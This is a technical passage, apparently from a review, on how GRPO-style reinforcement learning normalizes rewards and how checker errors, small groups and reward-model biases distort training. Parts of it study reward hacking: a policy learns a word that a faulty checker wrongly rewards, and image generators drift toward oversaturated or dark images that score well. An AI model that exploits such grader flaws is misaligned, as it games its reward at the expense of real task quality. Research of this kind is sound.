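Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors and find that the rates vary widely. On the same set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, while a language model judge accepted 33.6% of them. If that judge's errors were independent, 96% of groups of eight wrong answers would receive mixed verdicts, and the differences in reward within those groups would come entirely from the judge's errors. The true figure is probably lower, because checkers' errors tend to be correlated within a group.

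Frequent false positives also remove the extra weight that standardization is supposed to give hard prompts. If the checker accepts wrong answers at rate f and rejects correct ones at rate m, it accepts a response to a prompt with success rate p with probability q = f + Jp, where J = 1 − f − m. With centring alone, the gradient is J∇p, so equal error rates on all prompts shrink every update by the same factor. With standardization, the weight on ∇p is J/√(q(1 − q)). With a perfect checker, this weight would be 10 at a success rate of 1% and 2 at 50%. The judge above also rejected 16.2% of correct answers, which makes the weights 1.06 and 1.02, because it accepts so many wrong answers that its verdicts on the hard prompt are almost evenly split.

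### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors change how fast a model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches, as long as J is positive. Gupta and Joshi find that this is mostly right, although noise also lowers final accuracy when training stops early or includes a KL penalty. In one experiment they describe, a model's accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the trainer reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals.

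An error that the policy can learn to trigger is much more dangerous. When a checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. The damage in these experiments depended on how often the model initially produced the trigger, multiplied by the advantage it received. Standardization should speed up this exploitation on hard prompts, because the first false positive among failures gets the largest possible advantage.

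How errors are distributed within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems and reversed test results in several ways, each with a probability of 10%. The table gives the best score on held-out problems.

| What the trainer reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
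| All results in a group together | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| All results of one response, independently of the others | 0.864 | 0.866 |

The figures for single responses come from only one or two runs per model, but there is a reason to expect this order. Reversing the rewards of a whole group changes the sign of every advantage, so on average 80% of the signal survives. A group of eight failures still gives no signal, because its rewards remain equal. When the trainer reverses responses independently, 57% of such groups become mixed, and everything the model learns from them is wrong.

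Both kinds of reversal change each response's expected reward by the same amount. Centring only subtracts the group's mean reward, so the expected centred advantages are also the same. With one success and seven failures, the success has an average centred advantage of 0.70 in either case. With standardization, its average advantage is 2.12 if the trainer reverses whole groups and 1.86 if it reverses single responses, because independent errors also change the standard deviation used as the divisor.

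### Overconfidence when outcomes are random

Standardization can do harm even when the grader makes no mistakes. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Stating the true probability maximizes this reward on average.

The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own true probability. A very simple model chose a forecast between 1% and 99% for each question. Trained with GRPO, it learned to forecast 1% whenever the true probability was below one half and 99% whenever it was above. The average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

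The second experiment used the language model Qwen3-4B and real data from CRISPR experiments, in which biologists alter genes in cells. The model predicted whether altering a given gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

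Suppose the true probability is 80%, and half the model's forecasts are 75% and half are 85%. All the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome.

| Outcome | Probability | Reward for saying 75% | Reward for saying 85% | Lead of 85% | Lead after standardization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | −0.288 | −0.163 | +0.125 | +2 |
| No | 0.2 | −1.386 | −1.897 | −0.511 | −2 |
| Average | | −0.507 | −0.509 | −0.002 | +1.2 |

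On the original scale, the two forecasts are almost equally good. The higher one gains a little when the answer is yes and loses four times as much when it is no. Standardization makes the gain and the loss equal, and because yes is the more frequent answer, training pushes the model towards 85%. The same then happens between 85% and 95%, and so on up to the highest available forecast.

Here the spread after a "yes" is small because the choice of forecast matters less when the event happens, not because of noise. Dividing every group's rewards by the same number would preserve this difference, as centring does.

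### Tiny differences between images

Repeatable errors by a reward model are harder to detect than random ones. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) describes such errors in the training of text-to-image models. Similar images often get nearly equal scores, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the differences into what the paper calls an illusory advantage. With one reward model, scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and with another the images became unnaturally dark.

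They instead have a judge model compare the images in a group two at a time, and reward each image by its *win rate*, the share of comparisons it wins. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt, and tested it on 600 other prompts.

| Training reward | Score for following the prompt |
|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 |
| HPSv2, a reward model | 58.77 |
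| UnifiedReward, a reward model | 63.62 |
| Win rates | 69.46 |

This is good evidence for the pairwise judge, but it doesn't show how much harm the division did, because the runs also used different graders. The new method still divides by the spread of the win rates. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a spread of 0.33. The best image then gets an advantage of 1.53 in every group, whether it is far better than the others or only slightly better.

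If the judge picked a random winner in each pair, the win rates would typically have a spread of about 0.19. Subtracting the mean alone would therefore give random verdicts somewhat smaller advantages than consistent ones. Standardization also divides by the spread, which removes this difference. Win rates can help when a judge compares two images more reliably than it scores one, but they don't measure how certain the judge is or how much the choice matters.

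### Errors from small groups

Sampling error remains even with a perfect checker. The bias that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* describes in mixed groups shrinks quickly as groups get larger. For a problem with a 25% success rate, the average success rate is 50% in mixed groups of two, since each contains exactly one success, and 28% in mixed groups of eight.

A group of eight is still too small for very hard prompts. The paper proves that when the success rate is below 1/G, where G is the group size, a correct answer's standardized advantage in mixed groups is lower on average than its large-group value.

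With graded rewards, the sign of an advantage can also be wrong. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a response whose reward of 0.5 is above the mean in a group of eight but below it in a group of four. Kim compared small groups with a reference group of 128 responses and found that such reversals were most common in groups of two and four. Deliberately reversing the signs of 5% of the advantages lowered accuracy by about four points.

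Dividing by the standard deviation never changes the sign of an advantage, but it can make a wrong sign more harmful. If two poems score 5.0 and 5.1 and both are worse than the policy's average poem, centring gives the better one an advantage of only +0.05. Standardization gives it +1, as it does to the better response in every pair.

### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is a larger minimum for the divisor, like the one in DreamerV3's rule. This requires rewards on different prompts to share a unit. With a minimum of 0.5, the dosing answers keep their advantages of ±1, while the poems' advantages shrink to ±0.2. With right-or-wrong rewards, σ never exceeds 0.5, so the divisor is always 0.5 and the rule is equivalent to centring with twice the learning rate.

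Li, Tian and colleagues combine a minimum with a limit on how far any reward can count above or below the group's typical value. The limit keeps an error from making the spread too large. If a faulty grader gave one of eight dosing answers a score of 10,000, standardization without the limit would shrink the difference between a dangerous and a sound dose from 2 to about 0.002. But a trainer has to choose the limit in units of reward.

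Wang, Li and colleagues object that shrinking or capping advantages only slows the pursuit of unreliable scores. This is true of a consistent bias. If a reward model scores darker images higher on every prompt, small updates in that direction accumulate, even with centring. But a minimum divisor stops prompts with tiny reward differences from outweighing prompts with large ones.

A trainer can also account for how reliable the scores are by multiplying each standardized advantage by s²/(s² + τ²), the share of the variance that is not error. In the table above, this factor is 0.2 for the poem and nearly 1 for the dosing prompt. The trainer has to apply it after dividing by the standard deviation, because that division cancels any factor applied to all the rewards in a group.

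To estimate τ², the trainer can grade each response twice and take half the average squared difference between the two scores. Subtracting this from the recorded variance gives an estimate of s². The method assumes that errors change from one grading to the next. A reward model that always gives the same image the same score would appear perfectly reliable, even if it consistently scored dark images too high.

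Shrinking also corrects only for error. With these figures, the poem's expected reward would still have 3.6 times the weight of the dosing prompt's.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers a different test of reliability, without repeated grading. It estimates the smallest change in the reward model's weights that would reverse the sign of an advantage. A trainer could then reduce the advantages that a small change would reverse. The test assumes that the reward model's real errors resemble small changes to its weights.

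Some trainers drop low-spread groups. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. In a test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they trained a model on only one quarter of the prompts at each step. Training on the quarter with the highest variance led to a success rate of 21.1%, compared with 11.0% for the quarter with the lowest.

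On the same puzzle, filtering raised the best success rate by 9.0 points with GRPO and lowered it by 0.4 points with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by σ. We would expect this if low-spread groups did harm mainly because division enlarges their effect. But filtering also added 16.0 points with PPO, which does not divide by each group's spread either. Wang, Gui and colleagues instead attribute the harm to the KL penalty and a bonus for varied responses, which act equally strongly on every prompt and so dominate wherever the rewards hardly differ.

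Filtering by variance assumes that a large spread reflects differences between responses. On FrozenLake, a game in which the player can slip on ice, the benefit of filtering nearly disappeared when at least 80% of the movement was random and much of the spread therefore came from luck. In another FrozenLake run, all prompts had similar variances and filtering lowered success by 5 points.

Kim's method uses a more robust measure of spread. It samples one extra response, subtracts the group's median instead of its mean, and divides by the median distance from that median. With two responses per update, accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 78.9% to 83.5%, although Kim's groups also included the extra, third response.

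This measure is less sensitive to a single extreme reward, but it can make the low-spread problem worse. In an odd-sized group with rewards of only 0 and 1, more than half the rewards equal the median, so the median distance from it is always zero and the formula divides by the small constant alone. The measure therefore needs rewards with intermediate values or a minimum for the divisor.

### Rare successes and rare failures

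Defenders of standardization can reply that a rare success on a hard problem also produces a small spread. A trainer may want to give such a success extra weight, since the policy can learn from a solution it almost never finds. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* proposes increasing the weight of hard prompts for a related reason, to compensate for the bias in small groups.

Giving low-spread groups less weight can discard rare successes. Suppose a batch has four groups split evenly between successes and failures, one group with a single success, and three groups with no spread. The four even groups account for just over 90% of the total variance, so a filter that keeps the highest-variance groups until they reach 90% of the total drops the group with the single success.

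The reply is convincing if the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer, as with the rule-based mathematics checker in Gupta and Joshi's review. But if a judge accepts 1% of wrong answers and the model is right only 1% of the time, about half of the apparent successes are errors, and standardization gives them the same extra weight as the real ones.

The same argument does not support extra weight on easy prompts. That rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers, often because of how they were written. On a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time, about 91% of the answers the checker rejects would be correct. Standardization gives a single rejected answer in a group of eight an advantage of −2.65, so most of these large penalties would fall on correct answers. A weight of 1/p, which stays near 1 on easy prompts, would emphasize rare successes without magnifying the false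 rejections.

With graded rewards, a trainer can separate rarity from the size of the differences. If a prompt has two reward levels, the spread is small when the levels are close together or when one of them is rare. Multiplying the centred rewards by the range divided by σ adds weight only for rarity. This factor is 2 for both running prompts, so the advantages become ±8 for the dosing answers and ±0.2 for the poems, and the ratio of 40 remains. A single success among eight right-or-wrong rewards still gets an advantage of 2.65.

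## Whether the choice changes the trained model

If training could optimize the responses to each prompt independently, any positive weights on the prompts would lead to the same optimum, in which the model always gives the best response. In real training, the weights matter because prompts share parameters and training stops after a limited number of steps. They also matter when the trainer penalizes departures from the reference policy.

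### Shared parameters, limited training and penalties

When prompts share parameters, the two rules can lead to completely different results. Suppose a very small network can give sound doses more often only by giving the better poem less often, so that the two probabilities always add up to 1. The trainer uses both prompts equally often. With centring, each additional percentage point of sound doses raises the reward on the dose prompt by 0.08 points and lowers the reward on the poem prompt by 0.002 points, so training continues until every dose is sound.

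Standardization cancels the gaps of 8 and 0.2 points out of their prompts' updates. The remaining factor, 1/√(p(1−p)), is the same for both prompts, because if one prompt's probability is p, the other's is 1 − p. The two updates are equal and opposite, so on average the policy does not change, even if half its doses are dangerous.

When training is limited, the choice of rule matters even if prompts do not conflict. Suppose a mathematics problem has its own single parameter θ, which sets the success rate to p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Centring moves θ at a speed of p(1−p), and standardization moves it at √(p(1−p)). The table shows how long each rule takes to reach a success rate of 50% with large groups, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate for centring makes both rules move θ equally fast when the success rate is 50%.

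| Starting success rate | Centring | Centring, learning rate doubled | Standardization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.3 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 108 | 54 | 20 |

If training stopped at time 20, standardization would have raised the success rate on the harder problem from 1% to 50%, while centring with the doubled learning rate would have raised it to only 1.6%. Given enough time, the model would learn to solve the problem under either rule. The difference is much smaller with groups of eight, because groups in which every answer gets the same reward provide no training signal. This limits the weight of the hardest prompts to about 1.4 times that of a prompt the model solves half the time.

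Bay and Yearick's simulation is of this kind, so both rules reach the same endpoint, and standardization leads on the hardest problems because it gets there faster. A third run, which redrew silent groups, was faster still but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

When training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference, the weight on each prompt affects the trained model even if prompts are independent and training is unlimited. A larger weight lets the policy settle further from the reference on that prompt, as in the earlier comparison of penalties.

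### What Adam absorbs

Most trainers use Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It moves the parameter in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. If every gradient doubles, the numerator and denominator both double, so the step stays the same.

Batch-wide scaling multiplies every prompt's gradient by the same factor, which Adam largely cancels, so it should produce nearly the same model as centring alone. Adam can't undo per-prompt standardization, which gives each prompt its own factor, because Adam rescales only the sum of the prompts' gradients.

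*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* points out that Adam does not fully cancel a shared factor that changes during training. In its experiments, Adam's running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, which is longer than any of the runs. If the shared standard deviation shrinks quickly as the model solves most of its problems, dividing by it enlarges new gradients relative to the older ones in the average, and Adam's updates get larger.

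Two experiments suggest that the choice can change the trained model. In *Part I*, a model trained on easy mathematics problems soon gave uniformly correct answers, so the batch-wide standard deviation of rewards became small. Removing the division by it made training more stable and raised test accuracy. On hard problems the standard deviation stayed high, and removing the division made little difference.

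*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) tested the same change, removing batch-wide normalization, in PPO, which uses a critic. Training reward stayed about the same, but accuracy improved on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. With normalization, the advantages grew during training because dividing by the standard deviation enlarged the small errors that remained once the model had nearly mastered the training set. Both experiments concern the size of the step shared by all prompts, so they provide no evidence about how to weight one prompt against another.

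### A step size for each prompt

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* gives the best technical argument for per-prompt division. The argument starts from the *curvature* of a prompt's expected reward, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a long step can overshoot, so a standard choice of step size is the reciprocal of the highest curvature that could occur along the step.

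The paper assumes right-or-wrong rewards and a single correct response to each prompt. It also assumes a simplified policy in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(v · θ), where v is a fixed list of features for that prompt and response. If M is the largest norm of any prompt's table of features, then

curvature of Jₓ ≤ 4M² · p(1−p)

The curvature is thus at most proportional to the reward variance, σ². In the one-parameter example, the second derivative of the success rate is p(1−p)(1−2p), which is never larger in size than the variance, p(1−p). When the model almost always fails a problem, the success rate hardly responds to θ, and the gradient changes slowly too.

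This lemma alone would suggest dividing by σ² instead of σ. But a step can start where the curve is nearly flat and end where it bends sharply, so the trainer needs a bound that holds along the whole step. The paper proves that within a distance of σ/M from the current parameters, the curvature is at most 2.5M²σ. The reciprocal of that bound is

step size = 0.4 / (M²σ)

which is a constant divided by σ, as in GRPO. The gradient on the prompt is at most 2Mσ² long, so the step covers at most 0.8σ/M and stays inside the region where the bound holds.

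For training without the division, the paper uses a step size of 1/M², which is safe everywhere. GRPO takes a longer step whenever σ is below 0.4, that is, when the success rate is below 20% or above 80%. These longer steps improve the paper's upper bound on convergence time, multiplying it by C, which is 2.5 times σ averaged over prompts and steps. In runs on GSM8K, C ended at 0.28 for easy problems and 0.45 for hard ones.

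A smaller upper bound does not guarantee faster training. C was already below 1 in the first 100 steps of those runs, when all the rules performed alike. The variance is also only an upper bound on the curvature. In the one-parameter example, the second derivative is zero at p = 0.5, where the variance is largest. In a real language model, an approximate measure of curvature had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance at the same point in training.

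### Speed or value

The proof also requires the features of different prompts to be perpendicular, so that a step on one prompt leaves the responses to all other prompts unchanged. On GSM8K, the gradients of different problems were close to perpendicular at the start of training but became more strongly coupled as it went on.

If prompts were exactly perpendicular, improving on one could not cause a loss on another, and any positive weights would lead to the same optimum. The theorem therefore shows that standardization may reach that optimum sooner, but it cannot show that standardization correctly balances prompts that conflict.

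The same distinction applies to graded rewards. Dividing all the rewards on a prompt by 40 also divides the curvature by 40, so a step size 40 times as large is safe on that prompt. If the poem prompt had its own parameters, a trainer would have good reason to use the larger step size, because the poems would improve sooner without harming anything else. But if the poem prompt shares parameters with the dosing prompt, the larger step size multiplies the poem's weight by 40 whenever the two conflict.

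The paper's own remedy for coupled prompts, IS-GRPO (IS stands for importance sampling), removes this weighting. It is the method described earlier that samples prompts in proportion to their spread. In its exact form, it divides each sampled prompt's gradient by twice that spread. If S is the sum of the spreads of all prompts, the expected update is

sum over prompts x of (σₓ/S) · ∇Jₓ/(2σₓ) = (1/(2S)) · sum over x of ∇Jₓ

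The spreads cancel, and the update points in the same direction as under centring.

The convergence guarantee for IS-GRPO does not assume that prompts are perpendicular, and throughout a training run with a 7-billion-parameter model it was tighter than the guarantee for centring. So if a trainer divides by σ for speed, they can use IS-GRPO instead and avoid changing how much each prompt counts. In practice this holds only approximately, because the trainer has to estimate each prompt's σ from a few past responses.

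### Tests on small models

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* also compares the rules in training. In one set of runs, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems divided into easy and hard. They used groups of eight responses and repeated each run with three random seeds. The rules performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, standardization led centring by about 3 percentage points on the easy problems and 7 on the hard ones. By step 500, the leads had shrunk to 2.1 and 2.9 points.

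The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training. The last column is for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 256 MATH problems, and each figure in it is an average over the last three evaluations on those same problems.

| Rule | 1.5B, GSM8K easy | 1.5B, GSM8K hard | 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 7B, MATH levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt standardization | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 |
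| Batch-wide scaling | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 | 85.4 |
| Centring alone | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 | 86.1 |
| IS-GRPO | not tested | not tested | not tested | 87.1 |

Batch-wide scaling and centring put the same relative weights on prompts, so the 1.0 to 1.6 point lead of batch-wide scaling at the smaller size must come from the length of the steps or from chance. The lead of standardization over batch-wide scaling, which was 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6 points, is a better measure of the weights' effect. On the hard problems, results for the same rule varied between seeds with a standard deviation of more than a point, so a lead of 1.8 points over three seeds is only suggestive. All the small runs used the learning rate that worked best for centring, which makes it less likely that a poor setting held centring back.

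With the larger model, the three scaling rules gave indistinguishable results. Standardization finished slightly behind centring, but results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The model already solved 68% of the problems before training, so only a few problems still gave a signal, and their success rates were similar. In groups of eight, standardization can change the relative weights of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.5, and the factor is closer to 1 when the problems have similar success rates.

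IS-GRPO finished one point ahead of centring in the same test. It has the same weights, but it soon stops drawing problems that the model has solved, so more of each batch is useful. The 7-billion-parameter model was also trained on harder MATH problems. After that training, standardization was about 6 points ahead of centring and 2 ahead of batch-wide scaling on AMC competition problems. Each rule had only one run and the test set was small, so these leads are weak evidence.

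Hou found even smaller differences when training a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Four variants of GRPO had average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%, and two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for one run of the standard method. These results are consistent with a small advantage from dropping the division, or with none.

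Dr. GRPO omits the standard deviation but also stops dividing each response's contribution by the response's length, which complicates the comparison. The paper that introduced the method reported similar accuracy with shorter responses, and the second change is the more likely reason they were shorter. A test of dividing by the standard deviation alone has to keep the treatment of length fixed.

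### Larger runs on mathematics

The largest comparison comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured its success rate on 1,000 problems that they had held back. To separate how fast a method learns from how far it can get, they fitted a curve to each run:

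R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₅₀/C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the initial success rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C₅₀ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

In runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues found that per-prompt standardization, batch-wide scaling and centring alone performed similarly. They adopted batch-wide scaling, which was marginally better and which they considered theoretically sound. They then built a complete recipe, called ScaleRL, and changed one component at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Returning to per-prompt standardization left the performance ceiling unchanged within their 0.02 margin of error. Any differences were in how efficiently the runs used computation.

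The scaling rule mattered much less than some purely technical choices. Calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in a test that Khatri and colleagues ran before they had assembled the full recipe.

The recipe also keeps the weights similar. It uses groups of 16, so the spreads of any two mixed groups differ by at most a factor of about two. It permanently removes every problem the model has solved at least 90% of the time, so most of the easy problems that standardization would emphasize are gone. The result shows that the scaling rule hardly matters in such a recipe, but the effect could be larger where spreads differ fortyfold.

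*Part I* compared per-prompt and batch-wide standard deviations, centring by the group's mean in both cases. It trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy and hard sets of 5,000 problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. Models trained with the batch-wide version were more accurate, the opposite of the result with the 1.5-billion-parameter model above, even though both studies used groups of eight. *Part I* attributes its result to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. This would make the difference an effect of step length. *Magistral* found no significant difference between normalizing by group, by minibatch or not at all, in test performance or in how fast responses grew longer.

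No rule had a consistent advantage on mathematics across these experiments. This is good evidence that a trainer with right-or-wrong rewards and small groups can choose any of the rules without losing much accuracy.

However, accuracy counts every problem equally, so it can't show whether a loss fell on the prompts that matter more. Suppose one training run produces a model that gives the better response 75% of the time on both the dosing prompt and the poem, while another produces a model that does so 90% of the time on the dosing prompt and 55% on the poem. The first model has the higher average accuracy, 75% to 72.5%, even though the second does better on the dosing prompt, which matters more.

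| Run | Better dose | Better poem | Average accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 75% | 75% | 6.1 |
| Second | 90% | 55% | 72.5% | 6.7 |

The first run has higher accuracy, but the second has higher reward. An answer checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so accuracy and reward always rank runs in the same order. Testing the disagreement about stakes requires prompts with different reward gaps between responses, all graded on one scale, with results reported separately for each kind of prompt.

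### Comparisons with graded rewards

The closest existing test, in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, uses simulated control tasks. Each group consists of several attempts from the same starting state, and an attempt's total reward can take many values. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changed the average score by at most 0.003 in all settings but one. The version with division scored lower on Pendulum, a task in which the agent controls a swinging rod, when the horizon was only 25 steps.

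In two of the settings where the rules performed alike, the spreads of most groups were within a factor of about three of one another, so division could change little. According to the paper, division may do harm because it gives starting states whose rewards barely vary as much weight as those where the model has the most to learn. Division magnifies the poem in the same way. The exception therefore supports the worry about unequal spreads, though it concerns a single task and a very different kind of model.

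*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested dividing by the group's standard deviation on open-ended writing with finely graded rewards. Its default method instead subtracts the group's mean and multiplies the result by a fixed 6, which gives the same advantages as standardization when the group's standard deviation is one sixth. This makes the comparison fairer than one in which standardization takes larger steps. Without the division, the training reward and the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose faster and peaked higher. This evidence comes from one diagnostic run.

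*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, provides a more careful comparison. It describes training an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. In one stage, the model learns to answer questions by searching the web, and a language model grades its answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The grader sometimes gave the same answer different scores.

Chang and colleagues ran this stage twice, changing only whether they divided by the standard deviation. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 55.8% to 64.8% without the division and from 49.7% to 58.7% with it. The run without the division was ahead at every evaluation. The randomness of the model's responses also increased faster with the division, with no matching gain in accuracy.

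They had kept only questions that the model answered correctly one to three times in eight attempts, so groups with a single high score were common. In a group of 16, their version of the formula gives such a score an advantage of 3.75, whether it is a full point above the others or only a tenth of a point above them because of partial credit. The comparison is direct evidence that losing this information can reduce accuracy. But grading errors probably caused part of the damage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing real differences in stakes.

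Agent tasks have also produced evidence on the other side. *GAGPO* (2026) trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on text-based household tasks and on shopping tasks in a simulated online store. Removing normalization lowered overall performance more than removing any other component the researchers tested. Replacing group normalization with ordinary batch normalization also lowered performance.

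Ordinary batch normalization usually subtracts the mean of the whole batch instead of each group's mean. A response to an easy task can then receive a positive advantage even if it is worse than the model's usual response to that task. The second result may therefore show the value of centring within each group, which all the rules in this comparison share. The first result is harder to dismiss, because Adam should offset much of any change in the overall size of the updates. It suggests that normalization makes training more stable in some long, multi-step tasks.

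### What open recipes use

Recipes that developers have published in enough detail to copy do not agree on one scaling rule.

| Recipe | Rewards | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL | Right or wrong | Batch-wide |
| *Magistral* | Mainly right or wrong | Minibatch |
| Chang and colleagues, instruction-following and first two agent stages | All requirements met or not | GRPO |
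| Chang and colleagues, web search stage | Graded by a language model | Centring alone |
| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* | Finely graded | Centring, times 6 |

Chang and colleagues used GRPO in three stages with pass-or-fail rewards, and mention dropping the division by the standard deviation only for the stage with partial credit and an unreliable grader. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* makes a similar distinction, describing the division as often reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards but undesirable when graded responses receive similar scores.

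These recipes also weight prompts by choosing which ones to use, which can matter more than the choice of divisor. In most stages, Chang and colleagues removed prompts that the model never solved or solved more than about 80% of the time. In large groups, standardization would give a prompt solved 90% of the time 1.7 times the weight of one solved half the time, but the filter removes the easier prompt. Once the easy prompts are gone, the extra weight from standardization goes almost entirely to hard ones, much as it would if the trainer divided by the mean reward.
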